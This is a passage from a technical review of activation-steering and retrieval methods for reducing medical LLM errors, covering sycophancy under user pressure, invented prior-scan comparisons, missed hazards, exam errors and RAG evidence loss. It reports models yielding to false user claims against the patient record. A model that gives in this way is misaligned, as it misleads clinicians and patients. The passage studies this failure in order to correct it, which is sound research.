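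The largest gains come from a different task. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) gave models a patient's discharge summary, asked a question about it, and then insisted on a false answer. They define sycophancy as giving in to a user's pressure and hallucination as stating something the record does not support. The two are close in their tests because the unsupported statement is one the user has just made.

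They built the edit from matched pairs of replies, 140 for each behaviour. In one pair, the record lists an allergy to Percocet and the question is whether it supports an allergy to naproxen. One reply says it does not, and the other agrees that the patient is allergic to naproxen. As in the original inference-time intervention, probes ranked the attention heads by how well they separated the two kinds of reply. They then switched off the top heads to see which ones affected the behaviour, and kept only those. For each remaining head, the edit's direction points from the replies that give in toward those that follow the record.

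The finished edit has one set of heads and directions against hallucination and another against sycophancy. Each set has its own gate, which reads the user's latest message and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The hallucination gate looks for a false claim and the sycophancy gate for pressure. For one head and one token, the shift is:

a′ = a + α · g · ρ(t) · σ · θ

As in the basic method, a is the activation, α the strength, σ the spread and θ the direction; g is the gate's output. The last factor, ρ(t), shrinks after the first few tokens of the reply, so the edit influences how the reply begins, for example with "The record does not support that", and the model generates the rest without it.

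In one of the team's examples, a patient was under the Medicine service, but the user wrote that the record listed Endocrinology and that the model was wrong. The false-claim gate gave 0.78 and the pressure gate gave 0. When the user instead told the model to change its answer and agree, the false-claim gate gave 0 and the pressure gate gave 0.82. The gates are imperfect. In MedGemma-1.5-4B, the pressure gate had an AUROC of 0.942, but the false-claim gate had only 0.744.

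The team used 20 pairs to look for the smallest edit strength that changed the behaviour while keeping the text fluent and the medical content correct. They then tested the edit on 200 discharge summaries that they had not used to build it. Each summary had three sequences of messages, one for each behaviour and one for both together, for a total of 600 sequences per model. Each sequence starts with a neutral question. The user then contradicts the answer, claims to have checked the record, claims to have checked it several times, and cites a doctor named in the record.

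Without the edit, MedGemma-1.5-4B gave way in 570 of the 600 sequences. With it, the model held out longer in 551 and gave way sooner in 12. Gemma-3-12B held out longer in 487 and gave way sooner in 48. The count of 551 includes any sequence in which MedGemma gave way later than before, not only those in which it never gave way.

The weaker result for Gemma may come from interference between the two pushes. The team turned on one push at a time and scored how well it changed the behaviour it targeted without affecting the other behaviour. MedGemma scored 79 out of 100 and Gemma scored 50.

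#### Ordinary answers, judges and running time

On ordinary questions, the false-claim gate opened about 4% of the time and the pressure gate about 2%. The comparison of edited and unedited answers covered 625 prompts per model, including 25 legitimate corrections that could trigger a gate. For both models, the answers scored about 0.997 on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match. This shows that the edit rarely changes ordinary answers much, but similarity scores can miss small changes that matter, such as a potassium level of 6.2 instead of 4.2.

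A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged all the replies. To check its judgments, three researchers with experience in AI for healthcare compared pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them. They agreed with one another in all 18 comparisons, and the automated judge made the same choices. But the comparisons came from only three records, and the paper doesn't state how often the preferred reply was the edited one. The judge also gave its highest confidence rating in 94.4% of cases, while the reviewers' average reached the top rating in 16.7%, so a developer can't use the judge's confidence ratings to find the verdicts that need rechecking.

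The edit made MedGemma take 1.85 times as long to run and Gemma 1.03 times as long. An 85% increase may be acceptable for a 4-billion-parameter model, since the model is fast to begin with.

Tripathi and colleagues used a one-line prompt that told the model to answer from the record. They did not test a prompt that also told it to stick to the record when a user disagrees, and they did not try random directions in place of the computed ones. Without these comparisons, it is hard to know how much of the improvement requires the edit.

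#### What the model had to know

In this study, the correct answer was always in the prompt. The model had to repeat what the record contained while a user insisted on something else, and it could do this without recalling any medical knowledge.

In the earlier example, the patient's record lists simvastatin. If the clinician insists that it lists a different statin, this edit could help the model stick to the record. If the clinician asks whether clarithromycin is safe with simvastatin, the record doesn't contain the answer, and the study provides no evidence on whether the edit would help. A chart assistant such as ChatEHR constantly faces the first problem, whereas a tool that answers drug questions from memory mostly faces the second.

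### Whether a stronger model does as well

The study also compared 20 model configurations, including the two edited models, on 10 records at five levels of pressure. The table gives scores for some configurations at the highest level, where the user cites a doctor. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
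| MedGemma-1.5, unedited | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5, edited | 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3, unedited | 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3, edited | 12 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MedGemma, unedited | 27 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4, unedited | 31 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS, unedited | 120 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra, unedited | 253 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini, unedited | not public | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
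| Claude Sonnet 5, unedited | not public | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, unedited | not public | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unedited | not public | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Stronger models do about as well without editing. OpenAI's o4-mini (a small reasoning model from 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both had perfect scores at all five levels. A hospital that already uses such a model would gain little or nothing from the edit, even if it had the access needed to apply it.

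The edit is more useful to a hospital that has to run a small model on its own hardware. The team ran both edited models on a single consumer graphics card, which could not hold a model with 120 billion or more parameters without heavy compression. Using a moderately larger open model would not have solved the problem, because the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 nearly always gave in at the highest level.

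The table covers only 10 records, which is too few to rank the best models. Scores of 0.9 and 1.0 differ by a single record, and even a model that succeeds on all ten could have a true failure rate of about 25%. The gap between 0 and 0.9 or more is far too large to be due to chance.

The small models also fail only after repeated pressure. At the first contradiction, the unedited MedGemma-1.5 still scored between 0.6 and 0.9. Clinicians who challenge an answer only once would therefore see a smaller benefit from editing than the results on the 551 sequences suggest.

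### X-ray reports and image questions

Models that write X-ray reports often compare the image with an earlier scan they were never given, using phrases such as "no interval change". They learn this from their training data. In one widely used collection, more than 76% of reports mention an earlier exam. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) present an edit designed to stop this.

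Comparisons and diseases appear together in reports, so a direction that suppresses comparisons may also suppress mentions of disease. The team collected pairs of reports on the same image, one with comparisons and one without. A language model sorted the findings into groups, such as improved, worsened and unchanged. The team then computed a direction for each group, removed the overlap between these directions and averaged them. This was meant to keep what the groups share, the use of comparison, and cancel out the medical content.

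Editing BiomedGPT lowered a detector's average score for invented comparisons from 0.237 to 0.189. It also raised the F1 for clinical findings from 0.224 to 0.321, a large improvement but still a low score. Random directions did not reduce the comparisons. A direction computed without the sorting step barely reduced the detector's score and lowered the F1 to 0.172, so the sorting seems to matter a lot.

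The same direction also lowered the detector's score on X-ray reports from two other collections, by 31% and 37%. These figures are for the best setting on each collection, though, and a hospital would have to find its own. Unlike retraining, an edit can also be switched off when an earlier scan is available and a comparison is appropriate.

Other results are less encouraging. In the setting that gave the best F1, the share of words that signal a comparison fell only from 0.81% to 0.79%. In one of the paper's four example cases, the edited report dropped pulmonary edema, which both the radiologist and the unedited model had reported. The edit also raised the detector's score slightly on a second model and had no effect on a third, LLaVA-Med. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the LLaVA-Med result to how that model takes in images. But the model's detector score was only 0.05 before the edit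 and its reports contained no comparison words, so there was little to remove.

For questions about medical images, two newer methods supply the edit with evidence about the case. *MEDA*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, first retrieves the visual signs that would decide the question, such as a blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm when a user asks about fluid around the lungs. It then uses these signs to guide the edit and adds diagnostic principles to the prompt. Across six benchmarks and six models, its largest reported gain in factual accuracy was 10.2%, on the chest X-ray collection IU-Xray.

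*Synergistic Perception-Reasoning Governance* (2026) uses a segmentation model, MedSAM, to outline the relevant anatomy in the image. Depending on the question, it then describes that region in the prompt, adjusts the activations that represent the image, or does both. The paper reports fewer hallucinations than with existing methods on both multiple-choice-style and open questions.

These two methods avoid a limitation of fixed directions, which contain no information about the patient or the question. They also make the edit's contribution harder to judge, because part of the improvement may come from the text evidence they add. A developer considering either method should first test that evidence alone, since this doesn't require access to the model's internals.

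*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) aims for finer control over written reports by changing one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time and measuring which type of clinical error each change affects. The paper reports that the procedure also transfers to CheXOne, one of the models in the pneumonia study. If such features are reliable, a developer could target the type of error that matters most in a given clinic instead of pushing the model toward truthfulness in general.

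### Where the gains occur

The evidence for edits is strongest for errors where the model has the right information in a patient record or an image but writes something else because of a tendency such as giving in to the user or inventing earlier scans. The main exception is MEDASSESS-X, which reports a gain of about 11 questions per model on questions that test recall. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested a closely related Llama model on 1,273 MedQA questions and found that fixed directions did not correct its failures.

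The answers in these studies are mostly short. MEDASSESS-X and the pneumonia models answer in one word, and each answer about a discharge summary is a single recorded fact. The X-ray reports are longer, but the team edited and scored only the "Impression" section, which is usually a few sentences. An edit that fades after the first few tokens may do little to prevent errors later in a longer answer, such as a false dose in the third paragraph.

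Nearly all the models whose size the studies report have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 27 billion. The gains also tend to be largest for models that perform worst without editing. NV-Reason improved, but it started with the same score as a program that always answers "yes". MedGemma started much higher and showed no clear improvement once it had a suitable cut-off. In the true/false study, PubMedBERT and BioBERT had the highest starting accuracy and gained the least. A hospital should therefore compare an edited small model with both its unedited version and the best unedited model the hospital can run.

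## Medical studies where editing did not correct errors

Three studies from 2026 tested edits on medical errors that probes could detect, and none found an edit that reliably corrected them. These studies used models with 7 to 8.4 billion parameters, while the studies that reported gains used both smaller and larger models.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues tried to make models detect medical hazards they had missed. The team used 400 messages, 200 written by a physician and 200 real ones from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction, an overdose or an emergency in pregnancy.

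The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the general-purpose model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless messages. A probe on Qwen's activations, with an AUROC of 0.982, classified 96% of all messages correctly, compared with 70% for the model's replies.

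The team tried four ways to close this gap:

- Concept steering used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The team switched off the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard, or set them to higher values.
- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder. The team set the 20 features most closely linked to hazards to their average level in detected cases, or to twice that level.
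- Activation patching added a direction at layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers. The direction was the mean activation for detected hazards minus the mean for missed ones.
- Truthfulness-vector steering added the same kind of direction at layer 23.

| Method | Strength | Misses corrected | Detections disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (control) | concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
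| Feature steering | 1× or 2× | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction (control) | 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction (control) | 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Concept steering disrupted more than half of the correct hazard detections, and switching off random concepts had much the same effect. The hazard concepts were almost as active for missed hazards as for detected ones, so they apparently had little influence on Steerling's replies.

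Neither feature steering nor a control with random features had any effect. The team suggests that later layers compensated for the edit. But a fault in the code could produce the same result, and the paper describes no check that the edit reached the model.

The truthfulness vector at strength 10 gave the best result, correcting 24% of the misses and disrupting 6% of the detections. Qwen would still have missed 64 of the 144 hazards, so this edit could not serve as the only safeguard.

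#### How far to trust the best result

The team reached its four-hour computing limit before running a random control at strength 10. At strength 5, the truthfulness vector produced a net gain of 10 detections, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6, so the choice of direction probably mattered.

A bigger problem is that the team computed the direction from the same 65 detections and 79 misses on which it tested the edit. The paper describes no held-out cases for this method, although the team did hold out cases when it chose concepts for Steerling. Each activation contains 3,584 numbers, so a direction computed from 144 cases can easily fit their peculiarities. The edit would probably correct fewer misses in new messages.

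The paper also doesn't report how the edit affected the 256 harmless messages. As in the pneumonia study, some of the gain could come from the edit making "yes" more likely regardless of the case, which here would mean recommending urgent care more often to everyone.

The keyword search also mislabeled some replies. The prompt described messages from a care coordinator, so Qwen often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program counted as a miss. With a refined search, the unedited model detected 73% of the hazards, so about half of the 79 misses had been mislabeled. The team argues that this flaw affects edited and unedited replies equally. But it also used the flawed labels to compute the direction, which may therefore partly reflect differences in phrasing. Some of the 19 corrections could be changes of wording.

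The team sampled Qwen's unedited replies with some randomness but generated the patched and vector-steered ones without it. A few replies may have changed for that reason alone. This might explain why all the directions, including the random one, produced equal numbers of corrections and disruptions at strength 1.

The probe may also rely partly on style and vocabulary, so its high score does not prove that the model's activations represented the danger to the patient. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the model's first layer, where activations still mostly reflect individual words.

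### Exam questions the model usually gets right

Liu's *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* studied errors that should be easier to correct, because the model usually answers the same questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 MedQA training questions ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". These made up 31% of all wrong answers. Most of the other wrong answers contained false medical facts or faulty logic.

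Probes could detect overthinking, though not very well. At the best layer, a probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Distinguishing overthinking from other errors was harder, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other".

For each of the three kinds of error, Liu computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for that error from the mean for correct answers. Liu then tested edits on all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. One edit used the direction for whichever kind of error the activations most resembled. Another added the average of the three directions on every question. Two further edits in the table either removed a direction or used a small neural network.

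| Edit | Answers corrected | Answers disrupted | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction matched to the error | about 142 | about 144 | −0.2 |
| Average direction | about 125 | about 279 | −12.1 |
| Overthinking direction removed | 131 | 177 | −3.6 |
| Learned non-linear edit | 140 | 104 | +2.8 |

The matched direction changed many answers, but the corrections and disruptions cancelled out. Some of these answers would have changed without the edit because they were slightly random. Llama's unedited accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

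Liu tested 29 settings of fixed directions, including edits at several layers, directions taken from probes, and directions computed from activations just before the answer began. None improved accuracy significantly, and the largest gain was 1.8 points. Nine settings on Qwen 2.5 7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. On 300 science and engineering questions, the matched direction made no net difference.

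Each test had only about 20% statistical power. Liu argues that the 29 results are far more decisive together, because their probability would be below 10⁻¹⁵ if the true gain were 2.5 points or more. A probability that low would require the tests to be independent, but they share a model, a set of questions and many of their directions. The 95% interval for the matched direction, −2.8 to +2.4 points, is more useful. It makes a gain of more than about 30 questions unlikely for that edit.

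Changing the prompt also did little to correct these errors. The best of ten variants gained only 0.6 points, but taking the most common of ten sampled answers did help.

#### The overlap measure

To explain the failure, Liu measured how much of each direction was specific to one kind of error. Let v be the direction for overthinking and s the average direction for all three kinds of error, scaled to length 1. The specificity ratio is the share of v's squared length that remains after removing the part along s:

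specificity = ‖v − (v·s)s‖² / ‖v‖²

Suppose each direction had only two numbers, with s = (1, 0) for the general direction from wrong answers to right ones and v = (0.94, 0.34) for the overthinking direction. Removing the part of v along s leaves (0, 0.34), whose squared length is about 0.12. Liu's result for Llama was 0.119, so about 88% of the overthinking direction's squared length lies along the general direction.

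Liu interprets this as overlap with the computation that produces right answers. On its own, the ratio shows only that different kinds of error have similar directions. Liu also compares it with the direction for refusing harmful requests, which has a specificity of 0.999 and did respond to steering. But this comparison is weak evidence about which directions a developer can steer, because each activation contains 4,096 numbers and almost any unrelated direction would have a specificity above 0.99.

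#### Removing the direction

The erasure test is better evidence. Liu removed the part of each layer-16 activation that lay along the overthinking direction. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points (p = 0.01), though it should have changed little if the model did not use that direction. As a control, Liu removed ten random directions, one at a time, on 300 questions. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average, and the largest drop was 2.0 points.

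The model therefore seems to need something along this direction to reach correct answers. The error signal may share the direction with useful computation, or the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning. Liu acknowledges that the results fit both explanations equally well. The finding also needs to be replicated, because a variant that adjusted for the natural spread of the activations lost only 2.1 points, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

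#### Checking the code and trying a more flexible edit

To test whether a software fault explained the failure, Liu used the same code to steer refusals. The unedited model refused 4 of 50 borderline requests. Steering it away from compliance raised this to as many as 9, while steering it toward compliance made little difference. Across the settings, seven requests drew more refusals when the model was steered away from compliance than toward it, and none drew fewer (p = 0.008). The effect is small, but it shows that the code could change the model's behaviour in the intended direction. The exam edits also affected the model, changing 38–56% of its answers in three settings that Liu reran. The edited model shifted toward one answer option, which suggests a general bias rather than better reasoning.

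Only one edit, a small neural network, significantly improved accuracy. Liu trained it to move overthinking activations toward the average for correct answers while changing the activations for correct answers as little as possible. Unlike a fixed direction, the network can shift each activation differently. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025) but disrupted about 12% of the answers that had been right. Unedited accuracy varied by 3.4 points between runs, which is more than the gain, so a developer should see the result repeated before relying on it.

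### Wrong answers across four models

Vankadaru and colleagues tested three medical models (BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA) and Llama-3.1-8B on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the expert-labelled and software-generated parts of PubMedQA. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the model lacked the fact.

The probes' AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 come from pooling the four question sets, which makes detection look easier than it is. Meditron got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of the software-generated ones. Based on the published error counts, a detector that recognised only which set a question came from would score about 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, close to the actual probes' 0.80 and 0.77. Within MedQA alone, the probes for these two models scored about 0.55–0.57, barely better than guessing, while those for Llama scored 0.77–0.80. So for two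 of the four models, the probes found almost no error signal that an edit could use on hard exam questions.

The signal was also spread over many neurons. A probe reading about 300 randomly chosen neurons worked as well as one reading the 300 or so that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A developer is therefore unlikely to be able to correct errors by changing a few "hallucination neurons".

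To test whether editing corrected errors, the team edited one layer at a time on a held-out fifth of the questions. They tried three targets: the top-ranked neurons, the main pattern of variation in the activations, and the difference between the means for wrong and right answers. Changing the top-ranked neurons moved the model's output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. Stronger edits did not make right answers more likely. The team made 16 comparisons, one for each model and question set, and found no significant benefit from targeted editing after adjusting for multiple tests.

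Some of these comparisons had little chance of finding a benefit. Llama got only 89 software-generated questions wrong, which leaves about 18 errors in a fifth of the data. The edits also seem to have been weak, shifting the output by around 0.01. The team rejects weak edits as an explanation because the response stayed flat as the strength rose. But a flat response could also mean that every strength was too low, and the study has no equivalent of Liu's refusal test to rule this out. It also does not report how many answers the edits corrected and disrupted. The study therefore adds less to the case against editing than Liu's does.

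### Why an edit can fail on a detectable error

A probe can predict errors from any pattern that accompanies them. For example, if a model makes more mistakes when a question mentions many drugs, a probe could predict errors from the number of drugs. Editing the activations to resemble those for a shorter drug list would not help the model recall that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin. The message source in the triage study and the question set in Vankadaru and colleagues' study are patterns of this kind.

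Several directions can also detect the same error equally well. Liu found that directions from probes and from differences of means sorted errors into three kinds with nearly the same accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%, although the directions differed. A developer therefore can't choose which direction to steer along from detection accuracy alone. *AxBench* found the same problem outside medicine, where the directions that detected concepts best were poor at steering.

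In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 500 general trivia questions at six edit strengths, and their edits corrected no wrong answers. They give two possible explanations. One is correlation, and the other, which seems at least as likely, is that they set up the edit badly. They edited only one layer and one position, just before the answer began. In the triage study, even random directions corrected a few misses, so the lack of any corrections here suggests that the edits had little effect on the answers.

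Editing can also fail when the model does use the direction, but for more than one purpose. If an error signal shares a direction with the computation that produces right answers, an edit along that direction disturbs both. Liu's erasure result supports this account and counts against the idea that the overthinking direction was only a by-product. The modest success of the non-linear edit also fits, since such an edit could avoid disturbing some of the useful computation. However, this evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of error.

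Later layers may also cancel an edit, because each layer adds its own output to a running total that passes through the model. Basu and colleagues propose that this is why feature steering had no effect.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) offers some support from outside medicine for the idea that models compensate for edits. The researchers steered a model off topic and studied cases in which it returned to the topic mid-answer. Features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary answers. But this recovery took many tokens, which is different from later layers cancelling an edit within one token. Compensation also can't account for most of Liu's results, because those edits changed a large share of the answers.

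### Why the studies disagree

The positive and negative studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Task | Where it edits | Gate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Keep to the record under pressure | Selected attention heads | Yes | Held out longer in 551 of 600 sequences, gave way sooner in 12 (MedGemma) |
| Ray and colleagues | True/false medical questions | One layer | No | Gained 3 to 5 points |
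| Basu and colleagues | Flag hazards in messages | One layer (best method) | No | Corrected 19 of 79 misses, disrupted 4 of 65 detections |
| Liu | Exam questions with written reasoning | One to five layers | In some tests | No reliable gain from fixed directions |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Exam and research questions | One layer | No | No significant benefit in 16 comparisons |

**The kind of error** is the best-supported explanation. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, the model only had to decide whether to give way, which it could settle in its first few words. An exam answer with written reasoning depends on a long series of steps, any of which can go wrong. Liu saw this contrast within one model, using the same code, where refusals responded to an edit but exam answers did not. In a small test on 100 questions, editing only the first half of the reasoning was especially harmful, lowering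 the score by 11 points. The triage study falls in between. Its models mainly had to decide whether to flag a hazard, and the best edit corrected about a quarter of the misses.

An edit can fail even when the model has the right information. Llama could usually answer the questions it overthought, yet edits along fixed directions still didn't help. For the simvastatin question, an edit might stop a model from abandoning a correct warning when a clinician objects, but fail to correct a mistake halfway through its reasoning.

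Ray and colleagues' result does not fit this pattern. Their questions test recall and their edit is simple, with no gate, yet Llama-3-8B gained 5 points. That is about twice the upper limit of Liu's interval for the matched direction on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the gain could come from the edit pushing the model toward one of the two answer words. Chance could also explain part of it, since the test had only 216 questions, but chance cannot explain the much larger effect that Tripathi and colleagues found.

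Gates seem to reduce damage more than they increase corrections. Liu tested them on 300 exam questions. An ungated edit lowered accuracy by 8 points, while four gated versions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.7 points, and none of these changes was significant. The gate worked poorly because its probe rated more than 93% of the tokens it evaluated as more likely wrong than right. The probe's confidence was also unrelated to whether an edit helped on a given question (a correlation of −0.002), so the gate could not select the questions where editing would help.

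Tripathi and colleagues did not test their edit without gates, so the gates' contribution is unknown. Another of their tests suggests that the directions matter more than the gates. They inserted a wrong answer into 100 conversations and then asked the model to recheck the record. MedGemma's false-claim gate opened almost fully (0.993 on average) even though the request was legitimate, but the edited model rejected information in the record only twice.

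It is still plausible that editing several attention heads could correct errors. Tripathi and colleagues had some evidence that the model used the heads they edited, whereas the three negative studies mostly chose layers and targets by how well they separated errors from correct answers. This difference could matter because how well a layer or target detects errors is a poor guide to whether editing it will correct them. Liu's edits at three and five layers brought no significant gain, so editing more places is not enough by itself.

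Model size does not explain the conflict, because Ray and colleagues reported gains in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the same size as those in which the other edits failed. None of the negative studies tested a much larger model, so they do not show whether edits would work better in one.

None of the five studies tested these explanations directly, which would mean using the same model, heads and gates on two tasks: keeping to a patient's record under pressure and answering exam questions with written reasoning.

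## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

An activation edit can't supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the prompt. Retrieval grounding adds the fact to the prompt. Software searches a collection of trusted documents, gives the model the best passages, and instructs it to base its answer on them. Researchers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### From the question to a checked answer

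Suppose a model learned in training that patients with kidney disease can take up to 40 mg of a certain drug per day. A new guideline has since lowered the limit to 20 mg, and a clinician asks what the limit is. A full retrieval system answers in six steps, and an error can occur at each one.

| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Form the query | Turns the question into search terms | The query leaves out kidney disease |
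| Search | Looks through guidelines, drug labels or journal articles | The collection holds only the old guideline |
| Rank | Keeps the passages that score highest | A general article about the drug outranks the new limit |
| Write | Drafts an answer from the passages | The model writes 40 mg from memory |
| Cite | Attaches a source to each claim | The model cites the new guideline for the old figure |
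| Check | Compares each claim with its source | The check confirms only that the source exists |

### How much of the evidence reaches the answer

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how much evidence a typical system loses in retrieving sources and writing an answer. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answer 200 questions, with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team used expert answers to list 1,924 facts that adequate answers would have to contain. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgments about which of these facts the system found, cited and stated.

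The search step lost more of the required facts than any other step. It returned 16 passages per question, but only 21.8% of them contained a required fact, and for 31% of questions none did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6%, and those Llama cited covered 22.1%.

The system ranked passages by similarity to the question, but a similar passage may not help answer it. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of it in its answer.

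When retrieval was added, the share of answers that experts rated factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The larger drop is only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about factuality, so this is weak evidence that retrieval does harm. But it shows that developers can't assume retrieval will help.

The results for completeness help explain why. When the search found a required fact and Llama cited the passage, Llama's answers included the fact 57.1% of the time, up from 51.9% without retrieval. When the search missed the fact, they included it 39.4% of the time, down from 46.7%. The model apparently left out facts it would otherwise have included because they weren't in the passages, and in a clinic one of those facts could be a warning about kidney disease.

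To improve retrieval, Kim and colleagues then had the model write out its reasoning first, so the system could use that reasoning to form a better query. They also added a filter, trained on the experts' ratings, to remove irrelevant passages. They tested the revised system on 2,374 questions from medical benchmarks and 1,278 clinical cases published in *JAMA*. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

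| Model | Benchmarks, typical retrieval | Benchmarks, repaired | *JAMA* cases, typical retrieval | *JAMA* cases, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The repairs helped every model, but GPT-5.4 still did slightly better with no retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of the established medicine in these tests, so the passages add little and can cause errors. The tests rarely cover recent guidelines, local protocols or a patient's record, which are the main reasons to use retrieval in a hospital.

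The repaired system also inherits the model's mistakes. In one child's case, Llama first suggested a parvovirus infection. The system then searched for evidence about parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

There is less evidence about the tools clinicians already use. Kim and colleagues write that evaluations of commercial systems such as OpenEvidence have often looked at answer accuracy or the kind of references returned. They recommend also testing whether the systems find and use the necessary evidence.

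### What only a source can supply

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested storing facts about users in an edit instead of in the prompt. Among the failures it describes, a model recalled a dislike as a like. As *TASK Memory* (2026) summarises the result, the model used facts cleanly at most 15% of the time when they were stored only as an edit, compared with 96–98% when they were in the prompt. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with doses, but a number such as 20 mg is at least as easy to garble as a preference.

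Medical guidance also changes too quickly for a model to rely only on what it learned in training. In 2025, for example, the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to show how a model can keep recommending a treatment that guidelines have dropped. It adds that outdated advice is harder to spot when the model cites evidence that used to be valid.

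In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Google researchers Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) measured how much retrieval helps with recent changes in clinical guidance. They compared versions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, from December 2025 and September 2026, and found that 140 of its US topics had changed in ways that affect care. They wrote 630 patient scenarios around these changes and had seven Gemini models propose a plan for each.

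Without web search or a supplied document, the seven models followed the updated guidance in 70.9% of scenarios on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 points, and putting the revised text in the prompt raised it by 15.0. The 15-point gain is a best case, because the models received the same document that the graders used as the standard. When the models received the outdated version instead, all seven did much worse than with no document.

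On the study's main set of 3,200 scenarios, every model did better with a short extract from the right topic than with the whole article. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.2% with the extract and 83.1% unaided. A full article covers many kinds of patient, so a model can apply a rule meant for a different kind of patient.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing up to five article titles from the catalogue, included the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions, where the condition was known, but only 56.1% of questions about unexplained symptoms. Retrieval should therefore work better for questions about doses than for questions about diagnosis.

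In the same study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios, then revised them after seeing recommendations from Gemini with web search. The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Retrieval probably explains little of that gain, since web search added only 0.8 points on the main set, where most of the guidance was not new.

### Old and conflicting passages

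A model may apply only part of the new guidance even when it is in the prompt. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* tested 14 models on 1,709 real revisions, including 152 changes to a dose or schedule. Each model received the old recommendation together with evidence from the guideline that replaced it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma recognised 94.1% and fully incorporated 60.4%.

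Incomplete answers are not always dangerous. Clinicians reviewed 144 answers that omitted part of a revision and judged 61 of them clinically incorrect. Typical errors included dropping an important condition or applying the new rule to the wrong group of patients.

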